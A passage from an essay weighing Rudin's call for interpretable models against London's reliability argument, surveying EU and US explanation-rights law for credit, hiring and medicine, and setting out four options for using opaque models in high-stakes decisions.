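London's objection doesn't work against Rudin's mandate where the mandate applies, because a hospital gives up no reliability by using an interpretable model that is equally accurate. The disagreement is about cases where the black box is better or has no interpretable alternative. London's argument is hard to dismiss in those cases, since a patient with a tumour would probably choose the model that finds more tumours.

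One reply is that a model's reliability is less stable than a drug's. Aspirin is the same compound in every hospital, but a model's inputs change when a hospital buys a new scanner. Rudin warns that accuracy can then drop substantially. The network that learned to read the word "portable" on X-rays could have done well on any test that used images from the same hospitals.

Rudin's other example is a model from the company BreezoMeter that Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. It rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models rated it dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Outsiders can't find out why, because the model is secret. London could answer that hospitals and companies should keep testing a model after they deploy it. This testing is sensible, but it catches a fault only after enough cases have gone wrong.

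The hiring study gives another reason for caution. The models looked fair in simple tests, but adding ordinary details about a company changed the result. An employer who relied on the simple tests would have had evidence of reliability and still been wrong about how the model behaved in use. Better tests would have caught this problem, though someone had to think of adding the details.

The comparison with medicine also has limits. Patients mostly want to recover, and an accurate model helps them do that whether or not they understand it. A person refused bail or a loan may want to contest the decision. To do so, they need to know which factors counted against them, and learning that the model is right about 90% of people doesn't help much.

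### What the law requires

European data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When Rudin wrote, it was unclear whether an explanation under this law had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The EU's Court of Justice partly answered this in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check. It held that people are entitled to an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula doesn't satisfy this.

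The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person ask whoever used a high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

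The right's start date is less clear. The Act in general has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply to this group until 2 December 2027. Anyone who tried to use the right before then would probably face a dispute over whether it had started.

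The group includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026) and systems used in employment (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The Act also makes an exception for older systems. If a private lender's model is already in use when the high-risk rules start, those rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

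The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act mostly doesn't cover medical scans, because it doesn't extend to the list of high-risk products that includes medical devices. Makers of products on that list have until 2 August 2028 to comply, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains.

American credit law is older and in one respect stricter. A lender that denies credit must give specific reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023). This comes close to legally requiring faithful explanations. A surrogate that matched nearly all of a lender's decisions but identified the wrong variable would not meet the requirement.

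In a 2022 circular, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders that having a model "too complicated or opaque to understand" was no excuse, as the ABA Banking Journal (2022) reported. The agency withdrew that circular in May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). National Mortgage Professional reports a similar circular from May 2026 in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*. The duty doesn't depend on either circular, because it is in the law and the regulation.

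Regulation B stopped recognising claims based on a neutral rule's unequal effects on different groups on 21 July 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). This may make accurate reasons more important, because an applicant who suspects discrimination now has more need to know which factors the lender scored.

Lenders might prefer to give counterfactual explanations, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified". Such a statement can be true of the model, but Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person. An applicant who can't reduce their debt but could easily raise their income would get the wrong advice, and the lender may not have the data to tell which change is easier for them.

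No equally general duty covers hiring, but some states are adding rules. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies when automated technology contributes to an adverse outcome, which Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) defines as materially reduced access to an opportunity or service, or materially worse terms. Within 30 days, the organisation must describe the decision in plain language and explain the technology's role, according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

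Colorado may be slow to enforce its law. In June, LawFuel reported that a court had stayed enforcement while xAI challenges the law. The state's attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that this promise isn't binding.

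None of these laws requires an interpretable model. An employer could describe the technology's role by telling a rejected applicant that a language model had scored their CV against the job's requirements, without explaining why the score was low.

### Four ways to proceed without a readable model

The most cautious option is to keep uninterpretable models out of high-stakes decisions. In American lending, the law may already require this, since a lender that can't find out which factors its model scored can't give accurate reasons for refusing a loan. But the human recruiters who would replace a hiring model are also opaque and often biased. In a 2003 field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs, and those with White-sounding names received about 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding ones. In medicine, excluding a more accurate model could lead to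 more deaths.

Another option is to use black boxes only where a person can check the output, as Rudin suggests for outlining organs. This works when checking is easier than doing the job, which is usually not true of screening applications. If a model passes 50 of 1,000 applications and a recruiter reads only those 50, nobody checks the 950 rejections, where most of the harm to applicants would be. Reading them all would remove the reason for using the model. People also tend to trust the output they are checking. In the bird study, participants accepted more than half of a network's wrong predictions.

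An employer could use the language model only to copy each applicant's qualifications and years of experience into a table, then choose among applicants with a published points system. Applicants could correct their own entries, and anyone could follow the scoring. The employer would lose whatever the model could judge from the whole CV but the table leaves out, though for some jobs that might be very little.

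Regulators could also accept mechanistic evidence as second best. The argument is that some evidence about a model's internals is better than none, and the hiring study shows that such evidence can lead to a repair whose effects anyone can measure. Banks are also interested. In October 2026, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos interviewed two Barclays analysts about their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability (*Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*). Monitoring requires a lower standard of evidence than giving a customer reasons, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation by the bank.

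In medicine, however, Basu and colleagues introduced more errors than they fixed when they adjusted Steerling's concepts to help it recognise emergencies. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks, and say it isn't clear that current methods are adequate for the failures that matter most. If a court accepted a circuit as the reason for a model's decision, another expert might have offered a different circuit. A repair with measured effects is easier to defend, because people can judge it by whether the model's behaviour improves, whatever the theory behind it.

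The remaining option is to fund the design of interpretable models. Rudin calls interpretability for language models an important direction for future work, and CORELS is an encouraging precedent. But its developers knew what a readable rule list looked like, and there is no agreed equivalent for a language model. Funding also doesn't help people whose applications a model is processing now, and companies have little reason to adopt a design that is cheaper to copy and harder to sell. Rudin's mandate would give them a reason, because once one such design succeeded, companies would have to stop selling equally accurate black boxes for the same task.
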